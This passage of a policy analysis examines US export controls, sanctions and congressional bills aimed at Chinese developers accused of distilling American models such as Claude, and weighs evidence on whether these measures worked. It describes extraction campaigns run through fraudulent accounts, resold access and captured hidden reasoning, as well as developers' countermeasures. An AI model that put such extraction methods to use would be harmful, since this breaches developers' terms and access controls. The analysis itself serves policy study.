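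Data centre operators in Malaysia and Singapore also have to investigate who owns their customers, and some will lose legitimate business or buy fewer American chips. A determined Chinese developer can still rent through a front company, and enforcement then depends again on what the exporter knew. The policy has also been inconsistent. BIS opened the way for sales of H200s to China in January, then restricted the rental of similar chips in Malaysia ten months later. That is hard to explain to a data centre in Johor that has lost its largest customer, but there is some logic to it, because a sale to a known buyer comes with conditions that a rental through a shell company doesn't have.

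BIS could use its licensing decisions under the rule to discourage copying. It could refuse licences to data centres that want to serve the companies named in the September advisory, and approve some that serve Chinese developers with no record of copying. Being named would then limit a company's access to computing power, which would give other developers a reason to avoid being named in the next advisory. If BIS refuses all of these licences, a Chinese developer gains nothing by not copying Claude.

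## Blacklists, sanctions and bills in Congress

BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, so that American suppliers need a licence to ship to it. The president can go further and freeze a company's property. Officials probably already have enough power to punish a Chinese developer for distillation, but whether they use it depends more on relations with Beijing than on the law.

### How a company gets onto the Entity List

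The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Its members come from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury. To add a company, the committee must have reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the company has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. A majority vote is enough to add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote.

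This test is much easier to meet than those in trade secret or contract law, because the company need not have broken any law. In 2018 BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed Chinese chipmaker accused by the American company Micron of using designs stolen from Micron. American equipment suppliers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. A federal judge acquitted Jinhua of economic espionage in 2024, but the acquittal didn't take it off the list.

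A listed company is also unlikely to win in court. Xiaomi got off a Pentagon list because a judge could review the evidence against it, but Congress exempted most export control decisions from that kind of review. In 2022 a federal appeals court refused to suspend the listing of a Chinese textile company, Changji Esquel, partly for this reason.

The committee's vote doesn't affect exporters until BIS publishes the company's name in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. An administration can therefore delay the vote's effect by not publishing the name.

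### What a listing stops

Most entries require a licence for everything under the export regulations, including ordinary office computers that could otherwise go to China freely. BIS normally reviews applications with a presumption that it will refuse them. Americans may still buy a listed company's products, invest in it or use its models, unless another law forbids it. Tom's Hardware's description of the list as preventing American institutions from doing business with the companies on it is therefore too broad.

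A listing wouldn't normally stop the company from querying Claude either, because BIS doesn't treat a model's ordinary answers as exports. It is also unlikely to deter a laboratory that already uses false names to get around Anthropic's ban on Chinese customers.

Z.AI is close to a test case for whether blacklisting stops a company from copying American models. BIS listed it in January 2025, under its earlier name Zhipu, for helping to modernise the Chinese military through AI research. According to the September advisory, it was copying American models by mid-2026. SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused of distillation, has been on the list since 2019 over the surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang. If both accusations are true, being on the list did not prevent either company from copying models.

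A listing does more harm to a company's supply of hardware, because a listed developer would normally be unable to get a licence for chips such as Nvidia's H200. But distillation needs few chips, so a listing would punish a company for distilling without making it much harder to distil.

### DeepSeek's unpublished listing

In June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms* reported that the interagency committee had approved DeepSeek for the list the year before. It had also approved the memory chipmaker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The Trump administration had held off adding them to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to two people familiar with the matter.

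Tom's Hardware connects the vote to a senior State Department official's statement that DeepSeek had supported Chinese military and intelligence operations, so distillation doesn't seem to have been the reason for it. Supporting such operations is a conventional ground for a listing, and a more serious one than breaking Anthropic's terms of use. If the administration wouldn't publish a listing on that ground even after a vote, a developer accused only of distillation had little reason to worry about being listed.

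Until BIS publishes its decision to blacklist a company, that company has the same legal status for exporters as one that nobody has investigated. The Next Web's *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* nonetheless commented that the decision had in effect already been made. Reuters reported that the lack of additions was probably putting more American goods and technology in adversaries' hands. According to a source, some companies that officials had flagged but not listed supplied Russian drones recovered in Poland.

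The six companies in the September advisory are therefore in different positions. Z.AI is on the Entity List, and DeepSeek has at least been approved for addition to it. Alibaba is on the Pentagon's separate list of Chinese military companies and is challenging that designation in court. The Pentagon updated that list in June for the first time since January 2025, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Department of Defense Adds Major Technology, Automotive, and Biotechnology Firms* (2026). The list mainly affects what the Pentagon buys and doesn't restrict exports to Alibaba or Alibaba's use of Claude.

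In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026, Congress also ordered the intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1.

The advisory doesn't seem to have put Moonshot, MiniMax or StepFun on the Entity List. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, wrote in mid-October that the government had listed no Chinese developer in response to the distillation allegations. A month later Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still calling for such listings.

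### Sanctions over stolen secrets

The Treasury Department's main sanctions list is much harsher than the Entity List. When the Treasury blocks a company, American banks must freeze any of its property they hold, and Americans may not pay it, sell to it or buy from it without permission. Foreign banks that need access to dollars often stop doing business with the company too.

Congress wrote one sanctions law specifically for stolen trade secrets, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which President Biden signed in January 2023. The president must report every year on foreigners who knowingly took part in, or benefited from, "significant theft" of Americans' trade secrets. The theft must also be reasonably likely to cause a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The president must then impose at least five of twelve possible sanctions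 on each company in the report. These include freezing its property, adding it to the Entity List, cutting off large loans from American banks and banning American investment in its shares.

The first announced use came in February 2026, against Operation Zero, a Russian company that buys hacking tools, and its owner. A manager at an American defence contractor had sold Operation Zero at least eight secret tools in exchange for cryptocurrency. The State Department's October sanctions on Linwei Ding's business network may be another use, since they also concerned stolen trade secrets. In both cases, an American court had already convicted the insider who took the secrets.

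Distillation involves no insider, and it is doubtful whether a model's ordinary answers contain a trade secret. This doubt matters less for sanctions than in a lawsuit, because the president decides whether there was a theft and judges rarely second-guess such decisions. The president might therefore be able to freeze a company's bank account based on an argument that would fail in court. The hidden reasoning that Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly extracted would give the president the strongest case. A laboratory that bought that reasoning from a reseller could also be sanctioned, because the act covers anyone who knowingly benefited from the theft.

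The president can also impose sanctions for malicious cyber activity that doesn't involve a trade secret. In 2015 President Obama declared a national emergency over such activity and authorised the Treasury to block the property of those responsible. His order covered trade secrets taken by cyber means for commercial advantage. In January 2025 President Biden widened it to cover confidential business information and attempts to gain unauthorised access to Americans' computers. That month the Treasury used the order to sanction two Chinese companies, Integrity Technology Group and Sichuan Juxinhe, over state-backed hacking.

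Opening thousands of false accounts is much milder than breaking into a telephone network. It could still fit the order's wording if the Treasury found the campaign posed a serious enough threat. The use of stolen API keys would make that finding easier to defend.

Blocking a developer might not stop Americans from using its models. Congress has barred the president from using these emergency powers to restrict the exchange of information, and two federal judges relied on that limit in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. An American company that kept running Moonshot's free model weights could cite the same limit. It would have more trouble defending payments for Moonshot's API.

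### H.R. 8283

Existing powers let officials punish distillation but don't require them to look for it. H.R. 8283, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), would add that requirement. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the bill, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended version a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026).

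The bill as introduced defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities to "replicate, develop, train, or improve" another model. The querying must also do at least one of the following:

- get around access controls, identity checks or geographic restrictions;
- use fraudulent or unauthorised credentials;
- break terms that specifically forbid using the answers to train another model.

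Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the number and timing of the requests, the coordinated use of many accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule.

The bill sets no minimum number of requests. It covers only foreigners, but that includes any foreigner who carries out an attack, in any country. A student in Toronto who trained a small model on 500 answers in breach of a developer's terms would meet the definition. It would very likely also cover the Shanghai researchers who trained a model on o1's answers and published a paper about it.

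The Center for Data Innovation supports the bill in principle but objects that its definition relies heavily on private contracts, which vary between companies, change often and may forbid harmless conduct. The center would instead have the definition require intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract capabilities. This rule is better because it would still cover the campaigns that Kratsios and the agencies described, but wouldn't let a developer expose more people to federal sanctions by editing its terms of use.

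Despite its title, the bill probably doesn't cover the theft of weights. The definition refers to "such querying", and a hacker who copies a file from a server hasn't queried the model.

Resellers fall under a separate definition, "fraudulent account network provider", which means a foreign business that knowingly gives people in China, Russia or certain other places access to accounts that a developer's location rules deny them. Officials wouldn't have to show that any customer was training a model, so a Taobao shop that sells hobbyists access to Claude would qualify. The definition covers only foreign businesses, which excludes American aggregators.

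If the bill became law, the State Department would have 180 days to determine "which, if any" foreign entities had carried out such attacks or run such account networks, and to identify any foreign government agencies that had materially assisted them. Whether an agency gave such help is a more useful question than whether Beijing was "likely" aware of the campaigns. A report to Congress would follow within 210 days of enactment. The department would also publish an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List" of those responsible for attacks in the past year.

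Just Security calls the bill "process-heavy" but defends the process, because officials normally build sanctions and Entity List cases on records that the public never sees. A report and a public list would make part of that work public. It is uncertain how much, since the report may have a classified annex and the list cannot disclose a developer's confidential information without its permission. Anthropic could still keep its account logs private, and outsiders would then have to take the accusation largely on trust.

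The penalties in the bill are weaker than its title suggests. The End-User Review Committee would have to vote on adding attackers to the Entity List, but only for attacks after the first assessment. If officials took the full 180 days for that assessment, the vote would be due 30 days later, and hardly any attacks would take place in between. The bill would not require a vote on the copying that DeepSeek allegedly began in 2024.

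The bill also says the president "may" block the property of the companies that officials identify, which he could already do by declaring an emergency. Its fines and prison terms apply to anyone who breaks the sanctions, such as an American cloud company that paid a blocked developer, but not to distillation itself.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimates that the committee's version of the bill would cost $35 million through 2031. That would pay for five full-time employees and the platforms for sharing information about threats. The estimate assumes that "very few" additional people and entities would face penalties and that American businesses would lose only a small amount of income. This is plausible if the government sanctions a few resellers, but it would be badly wrong if the president blocked a company as large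 as Alibaba.

### The Senate version

In August Senator Bill Hagerty, a Republican, introduced a stricter bill with another Republican and two Democrats. The bill, S. 5252, is called the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), or BLADE Act. The table compares it with existing law and with H.R. 8283 as introduced.

| | Existing law | H.R. 8283 | BLADE Act |
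|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying copiers | Optional | Required within 180 days, led by the State Department | Required within 180 days, led by the Commerce Department |
| Public list of attackers | None | Required | Required |
| Entity List | The committee may add a company by majority vote | The committee must vote on later attackers | BIS must add every company identified |
| Blocking property | The president may, after declaring an emergency | The president may | The president must |
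| Holding off | No explanation needed | No explanation needed | The president must certify to Congress that a waiver is in the national interest, and explain why |

The BLADE Act also replaces "querying" with "extraction" in the definition of an attack, a term that seems broad enough to cover stealing weights to build another model.

The BLADE Act would change the last row of the table the most. The public learned only from two people who spoke to a reporter that the administration was holding back DeepSeek's listing. If officials identified DeepSeek as a copier under the act, Trump could still spare it for the sake of a trade deal, but he would have to tell Congress in writing.

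An administration unwilling to do that could avoid identifying anyone, because the Senate bill asks officials to determine "which, if any" companies carried out attacks. Neither bill gives a developer the right to sue if officials find nobody. Administrations can also miss deadlines. A 2017 law required sanctions, chosen from a list of twelve much like the one for trade secrets, on anyone who made a significant purchase from Russia's arms industry. Turkey received Russian air defence missiles in July 2019, but Trump didn't impose the sanctions until December 2020.

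### The defence bill

Neither bill has become law. The Senate referred the BLADE Act to its Banking Committee, whose chairman, Tim Scott, is a sponsor. Bills that haven't passed both chambers expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so supporters have looked for a larger bill to add the text to.

In June Huizenga tried to attach his bill to the annual defence legislation. His amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026) put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department but kept the sanctions optional. The amendment apparently didn't get a vote. The floor schedule (House Republican Cloakroom, *H.R. 8800*) lists an amendment by Huizenga, but it concerns missile technology for Australia and Britain. MeriTalk reported that the House passed the defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206.

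The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text of the defence bill on 8 December. Any provision in it on model theft would not be binding until both chambers passed the bill and Trump signed it.

*Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes a milder proposal from October that would have NIST write guidance and bring companies together to discuss their defences. This bill would probably be the easiest of these to pass, because it wouldn't punish anyone. But developers already have the September advisory, and more guidance wouldn't give the government a reason to act against copiers.

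### Talks with Beijing

The administration had a recent reason to expect retaliation. On 29 September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List automatically to companies at least half owned by listed ones. Ten days later China announced sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, which are needed for strong magnets in cars, missiles and other products. The controls threatened American car factories. Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October, and each side agreed to suspend its new controls for a year.

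The two presidents then planned a series of meetings. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there could be as many as four in 2026, including summits in Shenzhen in November and Florida in December. Officials could treat each upcoming meeting as a reason to postpone a listing until afterwards.

Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in the July talks with the Commerce Department but said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, according to a Reuters investigation carried by AsiaOne. These positions are compatible if Beijing doesn't consider distillation to be theft, in which case a promise to punish theft wouldn't require it to act against distillation. An agreement would need to specify conduct that both governments oppose. The use of false identities and stolen payment cards would be a better starting point than distillation, since China also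 has laws against fraud.

Trump has traded away export penalties before. In 2018 BIS banned American companies from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment, which soon had to stop its main operations. Trump said he was working with Xi to rescue the company, and BIS lifted the ban that July after ZTE paid $1 billion and replaced its board. Supporters of sanctions can fairly point out that the ban gave Trump something to trade. But a Chinese developer may conclude that Beijing can get a penalty removed.

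### Arguments for acting and for holding back

Calls for penalties grew after Moonshot released Kimi K3. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the model had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into a single news cycle. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports H.R. 8283, says the bill would close a loophole in the chip controls, which China can get around by distilling American models instead of training its own. Hansen argues that the bill would keep new technology out of foreign hands and give the United States more time to develop AI safely.

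Both overstate what the bill would do, since it wouldn't close any accounts. Penalties work by making companies fear further penalties. The better argument for sanctions is that companies learn to ignore repeated accusations that have no consequences. Anthropic says Alibaba's largest campaign came after Kratsios promised in April to explore penalties.

Fear of sanctions works best on companies with foreign business to lose, so it should affect Alibaba much more than DeepSeek. But punishing Alibaba would also do the most collateral damage, because freezing its property would hurt American investors and merchants and almost certainly provoke Beijing.

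The quality of the evidence is another reason for caution. The September advisory has errors in its dates, which the government should correct before freezing DeepSeek's assets. Sanctions are also hard to undo, especially Entity List entries.

Acting against the resellers first would avoid some of these problems. They advertise openly, so officials could identify them without revealing intelligence sources, and Xi is less likely to cancel a summit over sanctions on a Taobao shop than over sanctions on Alibaba. Adding resellers to the Entity List would have little effect, because they don't import American chips. Blocking their property could affect them more, because they need cards and bank accounts to pay American developers. New resellers would replace some of them but charge more, which would affect a distiller that needs tens of thousands of accounts more than a programmer who needs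 one.

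## What changed after the warnings

A warning with no penalty can still work if people act on it. Chinese developers might stop copying, American developers might guard their models better, and American customers might avoid the copies. The table lists the 2026 warnings alongside binding measures and the copying that American companies reported. It omits bills because they aren't binding, and it covers events through early December, although the last entry is from November.

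| Date in 2026 | What happened | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 12 and 23 February | OpenAI, then Anthropic, accuse Chinese developers of distillation | Company accusation |
| March to April | Xiaomi's alleged campaign | Reported copying |
| 16 April | The House Select Committee on China reports on chip smuggling and distillation | Official warning |
| 22 April to 5 June | Alibaba's alleged campaign, as Anthropic first described it | Reported copying |
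| 23 and 24 April | NSTM-4 and the State Department's cable | Official warning |
| 29 April | Two House chairmen open an inquiry into American use of Chinese models | Official warning |
| May to July | Further alleged campaigns by Alibaba and Moonshot | Reported copying |
| 31 May | BIS confirms that selling advanced chips to Chinese subsidiaries abroad needs a licence | Guidance on a binding rule |
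| 5 June | NSPM-11 | Binding on federal agencies |
| 8 June | The Pentagon lists Alibaba as a Chinese military company | Binding, mainly on Pentagon purchasing |
| 10 June | Anthropic accuses Alibaba in a letter to senators | Company accusation |
| June to July | Alleged campaigns by Zhipu (Z.AI) and DeepSeek | Reported copying |
| July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot, and Trump and his treasury secretary threaten penalties | Official warning |
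| 2 August | The European Commission gains the power to enforce the AI Act's security duty | Binding on developers |
| 1 September | A judge sentences Linwei Ding for stealing Google's trade secrets | Binding on Ding |
| 8 September | The NSA, CISA and the FBI name six Chinese companies | Official warning |
| September | Anthropic accuses seven Chinese companies | Company accusation |
| October | The State Department sanctions Ding's business network | Binding on anyone who deals with it |
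| 19 November | BIS limits overseas computing power for Chinese companies | Binding on exporters and data centres |
| 20 November | The House chairmen publish their findings | Official warning |

None of the binding acts penalised anyone for distillation. The Pentagon listed Alibaba over alleged military ties, Ding had stolen files from his employer, and the chip rule applies to Chinese developers whether or not they copy. DW reported that in July Trump threatened to block American access to Chinese models and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent warned of sanctions. Neither threat seems to have led to a penalty for distillation by early December.

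### Copying after April

Alibaba's alleged campaign began the day before Kratsios signed NSTM-4, so it can't have been a reaction to the memorandum. But according to Anthropic, the campaign continued for six weeks after the memorandum came out. DeepSeek also carried on after Anthropic accused it in February. The count for DeepSeek over two weeks in July was about 80 times the count in the February post.

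It is tempting to conclude that copying exploded. Anthropic counted about 16 million exchanges in February, and the figures in its September report add up to about 190 million. But a developer can count only the copying it detects. Suppose that Chinese companies made 320 million exchanges in each period, and that Anthropic caught 5 percent of them at first and 60 percent later:

- 0.05 × 320 million = 16 million
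- 0.60 × 320 million = 192 million

The published count would rise twelvefold with no change in copying. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic was working on its detection tools at the time. Once it had tied a group of accounts to Alibaba, it could also add all their traffic to the total. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the Washington think tank SCSP, cautions that the February and June counts are lower bounds for different periods and that nobody has independently verified them.

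A developer could separate the two explanations by opening a few hundred accounts of its own, using them the way a copier would, and checking how many its detectors catch. It could then divide its counts by this rough detection rate to estimate the true totals. No developer appears to have published such a rate.

The campaigns that have dates in Anthropic's September report had ended by July. They are evidence that NSTM-4 didn't stop the copying, but they ended too early to show whether the much more specific September advisory was more effective.

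In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and concluded that distillation had spread from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use, AsiaOne reported. Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o to plan how several AI agents should divide up a programming problem. An earlier Reuters review, reported in AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), covered more than 80 papers and patents.

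The Alibaba and Meituan papers appeared before NSTM-4. If such papers become rarer, researchers may have stopped using American models, or they may only have stopped mentioning it.

### Two delayed models

The best evidence that something had slowed the copiers came from another Reuters report, on 26 November. In the version carried by The Business Times, two people familiar with the matter said Z.AI had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, that month but had fallen behind. The model has roughly 3 trillion weights. One of the two people said increasingly effective safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay. Z.AI had hoped to finish the model by the end of the year, but this person said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Three days before the report, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750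 billion weights.

A person quoted in *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) said safeguards had also slowed Moonshot. The company's larger problem may be computing power, because it rents chips abroad to train its models. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) relays a report that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive for Kimi K3.

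In the worst case, if Moonshot loses all its overseas computing power, it expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more. K3 came out in July 2026, so K4 would arrive around mid-2027 instead of January. But the chip rule still allows small amounts of rented computing power without a licence, and Moonshot is looking for more capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Z.AI has already switched on part of its own data centre, which uses Chinese chips.

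All of this comes from unnamed sources, and much of the later coverage repeats the same Reuters story, so the number of articles adds little evidence. The missed release date is the best-supported claim, since two people reported it and anyone could see that GLM-5.5 hadn't come out.

The explanation is weaker, because it rests on one person for each company and large models run late for many reasons. Google delayed Gemini 3.5 Pro for months because it kept missing its performance targets, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. An insider may also prefer to blame an American obstacle rather than a colleague's mistake. But saying that safeguards against distillation slowed a company more or less admits that the company was distilling, which makes it look bad. The safeguards probably delayed both companies, but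 nobody said by how much.

Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag at up to nine months, which is within the range seen since 2023. Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by seven months on average over that period, and at times by as much as 14, according to the research group Epoch AI.

### Safeguards, chips and warnings

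The chip rule had been in force for only a week when Reuters published its story, so it can hardly have delayed a model due in November. So far it has mostly changed companies' plans. Moonshot is searching for replacement capacity, and Asian data centre operators were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand, according to The Business Times.

Nobody in the Reuters story credited NSTM-4 or the September advisory with slowing a Chinese developer. The warnings could have worked indirectly, by leading OpenAI and Anthropic to improve their safeguards. One rough test is whether all American developers' models became harder to copy, since the three agencies gave them all the same advice. But Moonshot began distilling Google's and Meta's models after OpenAI's and Anthropic's became harder to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic had been complaining since February and had their own reasons to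 act.

This is only a rough test, because Moonshot's source also said Google and Meta had become attractive substitutes because of their latest releases. Google may also have improved its defences, but from a weaker starting point.

Moonshot's switch also shows that one company's safeguards can do little for the others, because a copier needs only one strong model that is easy to query. Better defences at Anthropic protect Claude, but they protect the American lead only if every company with a comparable model has similar defences.

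American developers had adopted or announced most of the recommended measures before the government recommended them.

| Measure | Earliest public signs |
|---|---|
| Blocking customers in China | OpenAI in July 2024. Anthropic extended its ban to Chinese-owned companies in September 2025 |
| Hiding the model's reasoning | OpenAI in September 2024, Google in 2025 |
| Making answers less useful to copiers | Anthropic said in February 2026 that it was working on this |
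| Sharing threat data with competitors | Anthropic in February 2026 |
| Checking users' identity documents | OpenAI in April 2025, Anthropic in April 2026 |

Of these measures, only Anthropic's identity checks are as recent as NSTM-4. Official warnings may have made companies spend more on the measures or apply them more strictly, but outsiders can't tell. Nor can they tell whether any developer followed the September advice to alter answers, since one that did would keep it secret.

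Hiding a model's reasoning is the easiest of these measures to evaluate. Google used to show Gemini's reasoning to users, and the AI researcher Nathan Lambert thinks it probably stopped because it feared distillation, as he wrote in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*

An experiment in *The Distillation Game* (2026) gives some idea of how much a copier loses without a model's written-out reasoning. The researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small model with 3 billion weights, on material from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. On a test of school-level word problems, Llama scored under 1 percent before training and 3.4 percent after training on questions and final answers alone. With the three models' reasoning included, it scored between 52 and 55 percent. The difference was much smaller on a harder mathematics test, where it scored 11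 percent without the reasoning and between 12 and 16 percent with it.

Summaries of the reasoning helped the student model, though less than the full text did. A developer that shows customers only a summary therefore makes copying less efficient but does not prevent it. The student's initial score was so low that part of the improvement may have come from learning how to set out an answer. The effect on a model the size of Kimi K3 could be quite different.

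### American customers

In November the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) published *Beijing's AI Playbook*, a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, meaning models whose weights anyone can download. The committees' Republican chairmen had opened the inquiry six days after NSTM-4. They examined three companies closely, and IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the details:

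- Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another produces summaries of about 250,000 customer support cases and calls a day.
- DoorDash, the food delivery company, has deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
- Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. The public learned this only after an independent developer recognised the underlying model.

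The chairmen called the three cases "illustrative, not exhaustive" and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Three cases can't show how common the practice is, and the chairmen concluded that much of it is hard to track. The practice was clearly widespread before the warnings. In March, Luong counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen on the sharing platform Hugging Face (*Two Loops*, 2026).

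These companies weren't ignoring the earlier warnings, because in the main ones the government didn't ask American businesses to stop using Chinese models. Kratsios wrote to federal agencies, the State Department addressed foreign governments, and the September advisory was for AI developers. The United States warned other countries about the risks of distilled models months before two House chairmen published a similar warning for American companies.

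*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that American companies choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good enough. Kimi K3 costs an average of $0.95 per task, against $2.75 for Claude Fable 5, according to *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* (Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is closer in price, at $1.06. A company can also run the downloaded weights on its own servers, which keeps its customers' data away from China.

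Airbnb and DoorDash didn't pay any Chinese model developer. A boycott by American businesses would therefore cost Alibaba less than their heavy use of Qwen suggests, and a ban on paying Chinese developers wouldn't affect a company that downloads a free model.

The chairmen compare Chinese models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress had to spend $5 billion removing from American networks. The comparison is only partly convincing, because DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its models would take six months but said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Composer 2 is a better example of the danger, because Cursor's customers didn't know they were using a Moonshot model and so couldn't replace it.

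The chairmen also wrote that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited a Zhipu model that, according to an American developer, could write complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which American officials and companies had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That gap is only slightly shorter than six months, but anyone can download Zhipu's model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

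The chairmen made 12 recommendations. They want the federal government to support American open-weight models, test Chinese ones systematically, and keep them out of government contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, and scrutiny of American firms that sell labelled training data to Chinese laboratories, a trade that does not involve false accounts.

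Only about one of the report's roughly 50 pages deals with penalizing copiers. The other recommendations would be useful even if Chinese developers had never prompted Claude. Like the earlier warnings, the report's recommendations are not binding unless Congress or an agency adopts them. Even without a ban, a cheap American open-weight model could change which models companies choose.

### How much distillation matters

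Even perfect enforcement could remove only what distillation contributes, and accounts of how much that is differ widely. The three agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' work, while Reuters' sources close to Chinese developers also credited engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither the agencies nor the sources gave a figure.

Lambert tried to estimate the effect from Anthropic's February counts. He thought DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a "negligible" impact on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax, he assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, or 150 to 400 billion tokens combined, far more than the 20 billion in one of the later training stages of Olmo 3, an open American model he worked on. He concluded that this much material could meaningfully improve a model, but he didn't consider it a crucial factor. At the same number of tokens per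 exchange, the 28.8 million exchanges in Anthropic's June letter would come to 288 to 720 billion tokens.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) approaches the question through computing power. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on it in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Epoch AI's tentative estimate is that distillation can make a developer's computing power go several times further, but probably not ten times. If the true figure is three, a tenfold disadvantage shrinks to

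10 ÷ 3 ≈ 3.3,

and stopping all distillation would restore the full tenfold gap. A developer whose computing power tripled every year would then need about a year to make up the loss, or less if it also found better methods. This is a large setback, though a temporary one.

Epoch AI admits that the evidence behind the estimate is thin. Some of that evidence comes from DeepSeek, which used its own R1 to train smaller versions of Qwen. The scores are percentages on MATH, a set of competition problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

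| Model | Weights in use | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Large student | 32 billion | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Small student | 7 billion | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Very small student | 1.5 billion | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The very small student kept most of R1's ability at competition mathematics but less than half of its score on the science questions. Someone who tested the student only on MATH would think the distillation was nearly perfect. This supports Kratsios's concession that copies look better on selected tests than they are. Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this is no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.AI's GLM 5.1. A student can also overtake its teacher if its developer improves it in other ways.

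SCSP's chart of a broad capability index complicates the official account. The gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1. By November 2025 it had grown to about 9, even though much of the copying took place that year, according to the September advisory. A later comparison put Claude Fable 5 at 163 and Kimi K3 at 158. Distillation could have helped R1 catch up, and the gap might have grown further without it. SCSP rightly says that benchmark scores alone can't show how much of the progress came from copying and how much from Chinese engineering. But the scores aren't evidence that access to American models' answers is enough to keep up.

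Several people came to think that distillation only partly explained the performance of Moonshot's Kimi K3. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, wrote that its results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone", The Decoder reported. Anastasios Angelopoulos, who runs the model-ranking company Arena, told The Information that Chinese laboratories "might actually just be really good at developing models". According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Dean Ball of OpenAI also said that distillation couldn't explain K3's performance, even though his employer accuses Moonshot of distillation. All three were giving their impressions of the finished model, without access to its training data.

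Distillation may also matter less as training methods change. The best models now learn partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training reinforces the successful attempts. Lambert points out that the model being trained has to make these attempts itself, so another model's answers can't replace them, and that the attempts use most of the computing power in this kind of training. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, he adds that Chinese laboratories have far less computing power than American ones but can devote a larger share of it to training, because AI use took off later in China.

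A developer could measure how much the answers from American models contribute by training the same model twice, with and without them. Only the Chinese companies have the data to do this for their own models, and they have no reason to publish the result. Z.AI's trouble with GLM-5.5 is the closest thing to such a test so far, but the model is unfinished, its delay has more than one possible cause, and it is only one case.
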